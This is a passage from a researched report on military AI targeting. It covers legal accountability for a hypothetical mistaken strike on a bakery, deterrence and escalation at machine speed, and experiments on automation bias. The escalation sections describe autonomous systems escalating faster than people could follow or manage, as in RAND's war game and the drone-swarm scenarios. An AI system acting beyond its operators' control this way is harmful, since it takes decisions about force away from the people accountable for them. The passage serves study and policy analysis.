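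Suppose the 300 scores average 95 per cent and are well calibrated. The commander then knows that about fifteen of the buildings are probably not military targets, but not which ones. In Himmelreich's terms, the commander controls the risk but not the particular mistake. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who orders all 300 strikes knows that civilian buildings will be hit in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that each strike was aimed at a building believed to be military, and that every bombing campaign involves some expected errors. This reply would probably succeed at present, but it becomes less convincing as the expected number of errors rises and as checking becomes easier.

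American prosecutors could use the War Crimes Act or the military's own criminal code, which also covers lesser failures such as dereliction of duty. The response to the 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people, suggests what to expect. US Central Command concluded in 2016 that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, because they had not known the building was a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative punishments.

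### Command responsibility

A commander can also be guilty of failing to stop subordinates' crimes. The legal scholar Neha Jain, whose work John Danaher discusses in IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, gives three conditions: the superior had effective control over the subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. The International Criminal Court's version of this rule, which Britain has written into its own law, covers a military commander who "should have known" of the crimes. The American military code has no separate offence of this kind, so prosecutors must charge a commander as a party to the crime or with an offence such as dereliction of duty.

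The "should have known" standard probably would not reach the commander who allowed 24 seconds per building, because the doctrine requires a subordinate who committed a crime. The analyst did not commit a crime, and the model is not capable of committing one. A court could treat software as a kind of subordinate, but it would then have to decide what it means for a program to commit a crime or for an officer to punish a program. Older doctrines about people who commit crimes through others fit a little better. Somebody who tricks an innocent courier into delivering a bomb is guilty of the bombing, and an officer who deliberately fed a false target to the model would be guilty in the same way. These doctrines still require the officer's own intent, so they do not cover carelessness.

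Armed forces also use "responsible" in a broader sense. Himmelreich quotes a US Army regulation under which commanders answer for everything their command "does or fails to do". A commander may lose a post or a promotion under that rule without a trial. In the bakery case, this is by far the most likely consequence, and the bakers' families would have no part in it.

### The responsibility of the state

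Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and nobody has to identify a guilty individual first. This holds whether the fault began with the imagery, the model, the analyst or the commander, because a state is as responsible for its software as for its artillery. But the state must have broken a rule, and a reasonable mistake made after every feasible precaution may not break one. Relying on fourteen-month-old pictures would be hard to defend if a drone could have photographed the bakery that week.

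On the merits, the families' best claim is against the attacking state under international law, but as a rule only their government can bring it, and only in a court with jurisdiction over that state. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian dead without accepting legal liability. Families whose government is weak, hostile to them or allied with the attacker may get nothing.

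### Suing in American courts

Some families of those killed on that airliner had already sued on their own behalf in *Koohi and Others v. United States and Another* (1992). They alleged that the Navy had operated the ship negligently and that the makers of Aegis, the ship's computerised air defence system, had designed it defectively. A federal appeals court dismissed both claims.

The claim against the government failed because the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows people to sue the United States for many kinds of negligence, excludes claims arising from the military's combatant activities in time of war. Judge Reinhardt, writing for the court, held that this exclusion applied even in undeclared wars. He gave three reasons why the exclusion exists. First, Congress did not want troops in combat to be cautious for fear of lawsuits. Second, it would make little sense to compensate a few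 victims of negligence when warring sides deliberately harm so many innocent people. Third, few Americans would want to punish service members for acts done to protect their own lives. He added that the result would have been the same if the crew had shot down the airliner on purpose.

The bakers' families would lose for the same reason, and the Act also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. But Reinhardt's reasons fit their case less well, because he had in mind sailors making life-or-death decisions in battle, whereas the database officer had fourteen months.

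The manufacturers had no immunity of their own, so the court relied on *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). In that case a Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, as the government's contract required. The Supreme Court held that federal law can block a design claim against a military supplier if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers it knew about. In *Koohi*, Reinhardt went further and wrote that neither the government nor its contractors owe a duty of care to people against whom the military directs force. The makers of Aegis therefore did not need to show that the Navy had chosen the feature at fault.

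The US Supreme Court changed the law in April 2026 with *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). A Taliban operative employed through the contractor Fluor had built a suicide bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The Army blamed Fluor's poor supervision, and a soldier disabled by the bomb sued the company. Lower courts had blocked the suit simply because it arose from combat activities under military command. The justices rejected that rule by six votes to three. A contractor is protected when it follows the government's instructions, but Fluor had allegedly violated them. The court also reiterated that *Boyle* would generally not protect the seller of a stock product, or of one whose specifications did not address the defect.

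A software vendor's liability now depends heavily on its contract. If the Army asked for a program that ranked buildings and left the method to the company, the *Boyle* defence looks weak. If the contract required a warning on any record more than six months old and the program gave none, the case starts to resemble *Hencely*. If the Army had the warnings switched off because they slowed the analyst down, the vendor is probably safe. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) makes the related point that a procurement contract settles what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for which risks and failures. A vague contract signed in a hurry may leave both unsettled.

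Even so, the families might not win. Hencely was an American soldier, whereas the bakers, like the airline passengers, died because the military aimed at them. The *Hencely* majority did not discuss *Koohi*. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) cites the District of Columbia and Third Circuits as examples of courts whose tests no longer stand, but *Koohi* came from the Ninth. The vendor would argue that the strike was the military's own decision, which *Hencely* still protects. The families would answer that they are suing over a defect in the model, which no officer chose. The families have the better reading of *Hencely*, but *Koohi*'s statement that nobody owes a duty to the targets of force may still defeat them.

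In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito predicted that such trials would become trials of the military, because contractors would defend themselves by blaming it. That would almost certainly happen here. The vendor would point to the old imagery and the 24 seconds, and would demand the documents to prove it. Alito considered this an intolerable intrusion on the conduct of war, but it might also be the only way for the families to learn about the 24 seconds. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could restore broad protection for contractors, narrow it further or leave the matter to the courts.

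### Suing in British courts

British law starts from a similar doctrine, combat immunity, which bars negligence claims about conduct in battle. The leading modern case is *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013). During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, one British Challenger tank fired on another, killing two of its crew. Survivors and relatives argued that the ministry should have fitted better identification equipment and trained crews to recognise friendly vehicles. In the same case, families of soldiers killed in lightly armoured Land Rovers relied on the right to life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

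The ministry asked the Supreme Court to dismiss the claims before trial, and a majority refused. Lord Hope wrote that combat immunity should be interpreted narrowly. It protects decisions made during combat, but does not automatically extend to choices about equipment and training that officials made long before the fighting and far from it. The court did not find the ministry negligent, and it warned judges against imposing unrealistic duties on forces in the field.

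This distinction applies well to automated targeting because so many of the important choices are made early. Buying the model, letting the imagery age and deciding how to train analysts all look more like equipping a tank than firing its gun. The commander's two-hour deadline is probably protected because it was set during the fighting. If the missile had hit British soldiers sheltering in the warehouse, their families could use *Smith* to support a claim.

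The bakers' families are in a weaker position than the claimants in *Smith*, who were the ministry's own soldiers and their relatives. Foreign civilians face a further defence called Crown act of state. In *Rahmatullah v Ministry of Defence* (2017), the Supreme Court held that this defence can bar tort claims over authorised acts of policy abroad, including at least some military operations that are lawful under international law. Claims under the Human Rights Act depend on whether people under bombardment come within Britain's jurisdiction, which the European Court of Human Rights has not decided consistently. The Overseas Operations Act 2021 also limits how late most claims can be brought. English law has no settled equivalent of the *Boyle* defence for the vendor, but the courts would probably apply the tort law of the country where the bakery stood.

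### War torts

In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed making states liable when their autonomous weapons cause serious violations of the law of armed conflict. She argued that such violations could happen without anybody acting intentionally or recklessly, so there would be no war crime to prosecute. She compared the weapons to dangerous activities such as blasting, for which domestic law often makes people pay for the damage even when they were careful. In *War Torts* (2022), she extended the proposal to all weapons and to lawful attacks that harm civilians.

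The bakers' families would then need to show only that the state's strike killed their relatives, without obtaining the vendor's code or proving what the analyst was thinking. The broader version also answers Reinhardt's worry about singling out a few victims, since it covers the rest as well. It weakens his concern about overcautious troops too, because the treasury would pay rather than the sailor. If the payments were large enough, a ministry would have a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent more such deaths, which in this case was to take a new photograph.

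No state has accepted a scheme like Crootof's, and the states that strike most often would have to pay the most. The Pentagon can already make voluntary payments to civilians it harms, but nobody can demand one. Another objection is moral: a fixed price for a death would come to look like a fee for permission to kill. That objection is weaker because the scheme would supplement criminal law rather than replace it, but families might well still receive money without an explanation.

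### What a log can and cannot show

*Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) notes that traceability is one of the five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Filler defines it as the ability to use a system's logs, data and intermediate steps to reconstruct how it reached an output. Accountability means that a human has to answer for the result. Filler argues that software can help here because it can preserve the information considered and the options rejected far better than a tired officer's memory can.

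The log of the bakery strike would show the score of 91 per cent, the analyst's name and the 19 seconds, but probably not the meeting where the commander chose two hours, the budget decision that postponed new imagery, or the salesman's assurance that old pictures made little difference. It would identify the analyst most clearly, even though the analyst had the least freedom to act differently. Filler warns of this pattern, in which leaders claim they lacked knowledge or control and operators take the blame.

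Record-keeping duties, such as those in the Senate's 2026 defence bill, could supply better evidence if they covered these earlier choices, like the maximum age of an image or the minimum time for a review. Someone would have to be responsible for each choice. Someone outside the chain of command would also need clearance to read the records and the power to act on them. Otherwise, a complete record can sit on a classified server for decades without anyone being held accountable.

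Navies solved a version of this problem long before computer logs existed. Filler gives the example of a captain who is asleep in her cabin when a negligent collision occurs. The bridge records would show that somebody else was on watch, but the US Navy still relieves her of command because she was responsible for building a crew that could steer safely while she slept. By that standard, the first officer to question about the bakery is the one who decided that 24 seconds was enough.

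## Theories of how machine speed affects deterrence and escalation

Commanders like the one in the bakery case cut the time for review largely because they expect a faster force to beat a slower one. Strategists ask what happens in a crisis when both sides reason this way. Deterrence means persuading an opponent that an attack would do it more harm than good. Fast machines can help with this, but they can also make each side afraid to act second. No two major powers with heavily automated forces have faced each other in a crisis, so the arguments rest mostly on theory, with some evidence from war games, a survey and the behaviour of trading algorithms.

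### The advantage of speed

Each side in a fight has to notice what is happening, decide what to do and do it. If one side does this twice as fast as the other, the slower side keeps responding to a situation that has already changed.

A remotely piloted drone loses time because its video has to reach an operator and the operator's command has to travel back. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, want a ban on autonomous weapons, but they accept that removing this delay gives a clear tactical advantage. If one drone responds to a threat in half a second and another waits three seconds for instructions, the second may be destroyed before its operator has seen the threat. A drone that needs no radio link is also harder to jam.

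Speed can support deterrence, since a government has less reason to invade if it expects fast defences to sink its landing craft. But an attacker could use the same weapons to destroy the defender's aircraft on the ground. In remarks summarised in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, Michael Horowitz said that fighting at machine speed may let a country win faster or lose faster. His 2019 article "When Speed Kills" traces the risks of autonomous weapons to their speed and to people's reduced control over them. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a talk on the same argument, treats arms races separately from the stability of deterrence, which covers the pressure to strike first in a crisis and escalation once war has started.

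### Automated threats and credibility

A threat deters only if the other side believes it. When two nuclear powers can each retaliate after an attack, carrying out a nuclear threat would be close to suicide, so the opponent has good reason to doubt it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that a state can make such a threat more credible by giving up some control over the outcome. He imagined two climbers roped together. Neither can believably threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where a slip would kill them both.

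Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, extend this reasoning to machines. A computer would launch whenever the programmed conditions arose, even if the retaliation would be ruinous. A leader who switches such a system on can no longer back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports an experiment on more than 100 British MPs and more than 1,000 members of the public. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and was threatening a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. In one version people controlled the launch, and in another a computer would launch automatically if it detected an intervention. Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat than the human-controlled one, and MPs were nine points more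 likely to support backing down in response to it.

The MPs' answers fit the theory less well than that figure suggests, because on average they did not find the automated threat any more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz think the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The threat also had a drawback for Russia, because it made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons.

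Survey respondents were told that the automated system existed, whereas a real government would have to prove it to its rival. It would be very unlikely to share the source code, and if automation wins concessions, governments without such a system have a reason to claim they have one. Giving in to a threat also makes sense only if it brings safety, which no one can guarantee if the system might launch by mistake.

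Similar reasoning applies to conventional weapons. In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023) imagines a navy that blockades a coast with uncrewed vessels and announces that they will attack anything that comes within a set distance. If the vessels work as announced and the other side believes it, they form a tripwire, which Sacks considers the most stable arrangement because both sides know what will happen if the line is crossed. If the vessels are unreliable and the other side does not know what to expect from them, nobody can predict what will happen.

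Troops have long served as tripwires. The Americans who reinforced West Berlin in 1961 could not have stopped the Soviet army, but killing them would probably have brought the United States into a war. Losing a machine creates less pressure to respond. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That restraint may have prevented a war, but it might not reassure an ally that depends on American drones for protection.

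### A threshold for striking first

Crisis stability exists when neither side gains by striking first. A small model with illustrative numbers shows how speed can weaken it.

A commander receives a warning that may mean an attack is under way. Let p be the probability that it is. If the commander strikes and there was no attack, the loss is F. If the commander waits and the attack is real, the loss is W. A correct decision costs nothing. The expected loss from striking is then (1 − p)F and the expected loss from waiting is pW, so the commander does better by striking when

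p > F / (F + W).

Suppose that the harm from striking in error is 100, and the harm from waiting through a real attack (W) is only 25 because most of the force would survive. The threshold for striking is then a probability of 100/125, or 0.8, that the attack is real. If the rival acquires weapons fast enough to destroy most of the force before it can respond, W rises to 100 and the threshold falls to 0.5. A commander who thinks a warning is 60 per cent likely to be real would have waited before, but now strikes. This change doesn't require either side to have become more aggressive, and the rival may have bought the weapons for defence.

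The value of p depends on how often alarms are false. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given hour of a severe crisis is 2 per cent, and a sensor network detects 99 per cent of attacks but also raises an alarm in 1 per cent of quiet hours. After an alarm, the chance of a real attack is only about 67 per cent, because quiet hours are so much more common. A commander using the higher threshold would wait, and one using the lower threshold would strike. Speed is most dangerous when it leaves no time to check a second, independent sensor of the same quality. If that sensor also raised an alarm, the probability of an attack would exceed 99 per cent, and if it stayed silent, the probability would drop back to 2 per cent.

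The model understates the danger by leaving out the rival's reasoning. A rival who knows that the commander's threshold has fallen has more reason to attack first, which raises p. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Other omissions exaggerate the danger. A commander has options besides striking or waiting, such as dispersing aircraft or telephoning the other side. Even a strike against a real attacker would leave heavy losses, so W should count only the losses that the strike would prevent, which may be very few if the attacker's missiles are already in the air. The model also assumes that the commander knows p, when in practice it may be a score from software that nobody has tested in a real crisis.

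### When two automated forces meet

In the model a person still makes the decision. Altmann and Sauer are more worried about situations in which nobody has time to. They imagine two drone swarms close together during a political crisis. The software on each side must react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, by evading or perhaps by firing before its own drones are lost. Sun glint that looks like a rocket flame, an unexpected manoeuvre or a malfunction could start an exchange of fire that neither government wanted. Engineers can test a swarm against copies of itself but not against the rival's software, which is secret.

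Altmann and Sauer point to cases where this kind of interaction has already happened. In 2011 two sellers' pricing programs drove an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. One program set its price slightly below its competitor's and the other set its price well above. Neither rule was absurd by itself, but together they pushed both prices up with every adjustment. High-speed trading also played an essential part in the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which continued until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. Two hostile navies have no shared authority that could halt their systems in this way.

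The comparison with markets is limited because armed forces can choose when and where to switch a weapon to autonomous operation, whereas trading programs run against strangers all day. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that armed forces also have a selfish reason for caution, since a fast weapon that makes mistakes may destroy friendly forces before anyone can intervene. Small drones also soon run out of power, so a clash between swarms would become a war only if people continued the fighting. But leaders would be talking after the first losses, when each side would probably believe that the other had fired first and would have little evidence except its own machines' records.

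### Misread signals

Governments in a crisis look for signs that the other side is holding back. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, argue that deterrence assumes human deliberation, forbearance and fear on both sides, and that automated responses undermine this assumption. They discuss a scenario by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in which the actions of autonomous underwater vehicles escalate to war, partly because one vehicle cannot interpret a warning shot.

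A warning shot is a deliberate miss, and it works only if the people on the other side realise that it could have hit them. Software that classifies events by their physical features may register the shot only as incoming fire. Programmers could write a rule for warning shots, but the side firing would have to know about it. An enemy who knew the rule could exploit it by opening a real attack with a near miss.

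Some existing rules for avoiding military incidents assume a crew on board. In 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) notes that this would have violated the US-Russian agreement on incidents at sea if the drone had carried a crew.

### RAND's war game

The American research institute RAND tried out several of these ideas in a war game, which Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, which Wong explained in the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could cause escalation at the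 same speed.

Players signalled resolve by changing their systems' autonomy settings, much as Sacks later proposed. The fighting in the game killed people, and Wong recalls that it was "a different game after that". The researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other and nobody would care. The machines also escalated in ways that people had not expected and could not manage.

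RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. It also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. If both findings about uncrewed forces are right, a government could reassure an ally with uncrewed ships that deter the enemy less than crewed ships would.

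A single war game can show that a chain of events is possible, but not how likely it is, because there is no second run to compare it with. The players can also explain why they acted as they did at each point. The rules or umpires determine how the machines behave, so if the designers assume that machines act too fast for players to follow, it is not surprising when players lose control. An article in War on the Rocks in September 2026 distinguishes exploratory games from analytic ones, which researchers run many times under controlled conditions to test a particular hypothesis. RAND described its study as exploratory.

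In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, ran a series of crisis simulations as a randomised trial, varying the rival's level of AI. *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this had no observable effect on the players' strategy, and that they generally tried to combine several instruments of power whatever the rival had. The result is reassuring about how people respond to the idea of an enemy with AI, but less reassuring about what happens when the machines themselves open fire, which is where things went wrong in RAND's game.

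### A lower cost of starting a war

Fast machines might also make deliberate attacks more attractive. Danaher argues that commanders may order more attacks when these are cheap and risk no friendly lives, and the same reasoning applies to governments deciding whether to start a war. Altmann and Sauer argue that using force becomes politically easier, especially in a democracy, and add that a swarm can overwhelm a defence by arriving from many directions at once. In 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 small drones, released from fighter jets at about 0.6 times the speed of sound.

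Altmann and Sauer concede that governments will not necessarily use a weapon more because it is cheap. Cheap drones may also help the defender by making an invasion more costly. A later RAND study, *Disrupting Deterrence*, found that a single technology typically helps deterrence fail but is not the main cause, and that the risk is greatest when several technologies make an existing problem worse. Cheap drones may reduce cabinet opposition to a war that a leader already wants, but they will not cause a leader who has no quarrel with neighbouring states to start one.

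Software could also influence that leader's decision directly, and Erskine and Miller describe two ways this might happen. In the first, automated self-defence, a machine responds to an apparent attack, perhaps a cyber attack, and its response amounts to starting a war. In the second, a decision-support system provides forecasts. Contractors working with American special forces have reportedly tested a tool for predicting Taliban attacks. A similar tool, used by a prime minister, might estimate a 70 per cent chance that a neighbouring state will invade within a month. That figure would serve as p in the threshold model, and a cabinet might be unable to check it.

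The cabinet would also have to justify the war to the public. Erskine and Miller recall that Britain's inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq reassessed the government's original reasons for fighting. That would be harder if the main reason was a forecast that no official could explain. Ministers can also blame bad human intelligence, but an inquiry can at least question the analysts who wrote it.

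### Nuclear warning and command

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case because leaders may have only minutes to judge whether an attack is real, and a mistake either way could be catastrophic. According to Altmann and Sauer, a ballistic missile may arrive 10 to 30 minutes after launch. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

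Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, considers how AI could raise the risk of nuclear war. Engineers would have to train a missile-detection algorithm on simulated data, since there is no large record of real nuclear attacks. An enemy could hack or deceive the algorithm. If officials trusted it completely, they might remove the duty officers, or a future officer in Petrov's position might accept a false alarm because of automation bias. Faster conventional war is another danger, because a government that fears losing its leaders and communications within hours may adopt launch on warning (firing before the enemy's warheads land) or give subordinates advance authority to fire.

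But Horowitz also argues that AI could give leaders more time. Suppose a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive, officers need eight minutes to confirm the launch, and sending an order to retaliate takes four. The leader then has eight minutes to think. Software that cut confirmation to three minutes would leave the leader 13, which might be enough to check a second sensor or call the other government. The extra time helps only if the software is at least as reliable as the officers and the government uses it to check.

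Horowitz expects the danger to change as people gain experience. At first they may trust a new system too much. After some failures they may trust it too little and ignore a good system that could have exposed a false alarm. Eventually their trust should roughly match the system's performance. He adds that slightly too little trust may be useful in early warning, because it would keep officers checking.

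Horowitz thinks the deciding factor is whether a state believes it has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike for it to retaliate. In the threshold model, a secure second-strike force lowers W, so its owner can wait. He therefore expects confident nuclear powers to take fewer risks with AI, and vulnerable ones such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan to find automation more tempting. He describes this as an empirical question that the coming years will help to answer.

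AI could weaken that confidence by helping an enemy find hidden weapons. Drones might follow mobile launchers on land, and sensors between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom might detect submarines on their way to the Atlantic. This matters particularly to Britain, whose nuclear weapons are all on submarines. Horowitz doubts that the oceans will become transparent soon, because underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly. Monitoring even British submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take a very large number of sensors. Mobile launchers can drive away between detection and impact. Erskine and Miller also think AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike possible in the foreseeable future, but they warn that leaders who merely suspect their forces are vulnerable may feel pressure to act early.

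The Soviet Union responded to this fear by building a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. In Schwartz and Horowitz's account, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

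Perimeter, usually cited as an example of reckless automation, seems less reckless under the threshold model, because a leader who is sure that retaliation will follow has less need to launch on an uncertain warning. But it could also start a war by accident if the sensors were wrong and the communications link failed at the same time. The analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand. Schwartz and Horowitz reject the idea because of the risks of malfunction and hacking, and recommend making the weapons harder to destroy. That seems the better choice for both Britain and the United States, since it also lowers W without adding a machine that might launch.

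Both governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear launches. Erskine and Miller regard this as necessary but insufficient, because a president could still end up merely approving the software's recommendation. The United States also has 18 intelligence organisations. If each builds its own AI system, the president could receive conflicting assessments during a crisis, or a single merged assessment that hides the conflict.

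If software had combined the evidence into a single score, Petrov might have had nothing to compare it with and less reason to doubt the alarm. As it was, he knew that the system was reporting only five missiles, and he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds. Soviet ground radar had not confirmed the launch either.

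## Experiments and surveys on how people use machine advice

Petrov had his own reasons to doubt the alarm. The British and American governments both rely on people like him, because they expect an analyst or commander to notice when software has picked out the wrong building. Experiments can give some evidence of how often people notice such errors and what affects whether they do.

### Too much trust and too little

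Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an analyst approves a bakery as a target because software has labelled it a depot. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when nobody looks at a launcher that the software missed. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than one's own judgment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes as an example. In its account, the ship's computer correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian and the crew overrode it under extreme stress, whereas Patriot missile crews in 2003 went along with their system's mistakes about friendly aircraft.

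Checking a machine's answer takes attention, so busy people tend to accept it unchecked, as do people facing a short deadline. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a tool was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so improving a tool can weaken the human check on it. However, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites evidence that people who have seen a system fail distrust it even if it is normally very reliable. People who are confident in their own skill are also more likely to refuse good advice.

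### An experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn studied how a person's background in AI affects how much they rely on it. They expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who know a little to rely on it too much, and people who know a lot to rely on it about the right amount. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their grasp of a subject.

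Researchers surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Russia and China. The samples were nationally representative except in Russia and China, where they included only city dwellers. Each person decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more rounds in which they had only seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden.

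In most rounds, a supposed teammate then offered an opinion, and the person could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right, which made eight conditions. In a ninth condition, the person received no advice and their first answer stood.

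The main result was that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after advice from the AI. Their chance of doing so was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The background score combined a short quiz, how much people had heard or read about AI, and their experience of programming and of using AI applications. In the raw data, answer changes were most common at about the average score, so the typical adult was close to the point of greatest reliance.

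People also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds. Those who had got every practice aircraft right switched their answers 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had got none right. A well-tested human analyst was the most persuasive adviser, but when the adviser was still in testing, people preferred the machine. Evidence of testing made a large difference only to people who already trusted AI more than average.

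The curve measures reliance more directly than bias, because it includes every change of answer, even from wrong to right. In the practice rounds people identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five correctly, barely better than chance, and somebody who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. Another result does suggest that knowledge improves judgment. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the changes made on the algorithm's advice were improvements for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with a lot. But the study compared different people at one moment, so it doesn't show that a training course would move any one of them along the curve. A short course might move a wary novice towards the peak.

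### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers call the results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

This comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture. Across all of these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They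 changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or a machine. The civilians in this comparison responded about equally to all the advisers.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would mean that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their algorithm aversion. That figure is doubtful because the number of rounds in the analysis is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's earlier answer, and keeping a correct answer after the AI has confirmed it doesn't show distrust.

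The difference in automation bias is more convincing, but its cause is uncertain. The cadets knew more about AI and identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, and many people started using AI in the three years between the surveys. Kahn and colleagues think military education probably helped, but concede they cannot prove it.

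### Random advice about whom to kill

Two American experiments found much heavier reliance. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed people eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions included a reminder that mistakes could kill children. The robot was introduced as fallible, and its opinions were in fact random.

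In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy in those cases was 54 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for their first answers. In the second, with 423 people online, participants reversed their identification in 67 per cent of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. It made little difference whether the robot had a human face or was a machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. People were less willing to change from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round, which suggests that they took the simulated killing seriously.

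These rates are not directly comparable with the West Point ones, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases of disagreement. Still, a difference between the tasks probably explains much of the gap. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas participants in the robot experiments could check the machine's advice only against a fading memory of an image, and never learned whether they had been right. An analyst with old imagery and 24 seconds is in a similar position, even with more training.

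Advice can also influence value judgments. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 62 American military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with a robot or human assistant. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing all the soldiers would result in about six million deaths in total, and sacrificing all the civilians in about four million. When the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot moved towards that option, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The assistant then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had followed the first recommendation changed their answers again.

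The robot was about as persuasive as the person, and neither had a very lasting effect. Because every cadet received advice, the study can't show how many would have changed their minds simply on being asked again. A choice between millions of deaths also differs greatly from deciding whether destroying one launcher justifies killing one family. Still, the study suggests that reserving the value judgment for a human, as the law on proportionality requires, won't prevent a machine's recommendation from influencing it.

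### What review does to a list of targets

A reviewer's alertness matters more when the machine passes on more mistakes, and the number of mistakes can be surprisingly large. Suppose, hypothetically, that an area contains 10,000 objects, of which 500 are lawful targets, and that a tool finds 90 per cent of the targets but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else. It produces 450 correct flags and 475 false ones. Its maker could truthfully advertise that it classifies almost 95 per cent of objects correctly, yet more than half of its flags are wrong because ordinary objects far outnumber targets.

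The final list depends on the people who review those 925 flags:

| Reviewers | Correct targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: reject 80% of false flags and keep every correct one | 450 | 95 | 17% |
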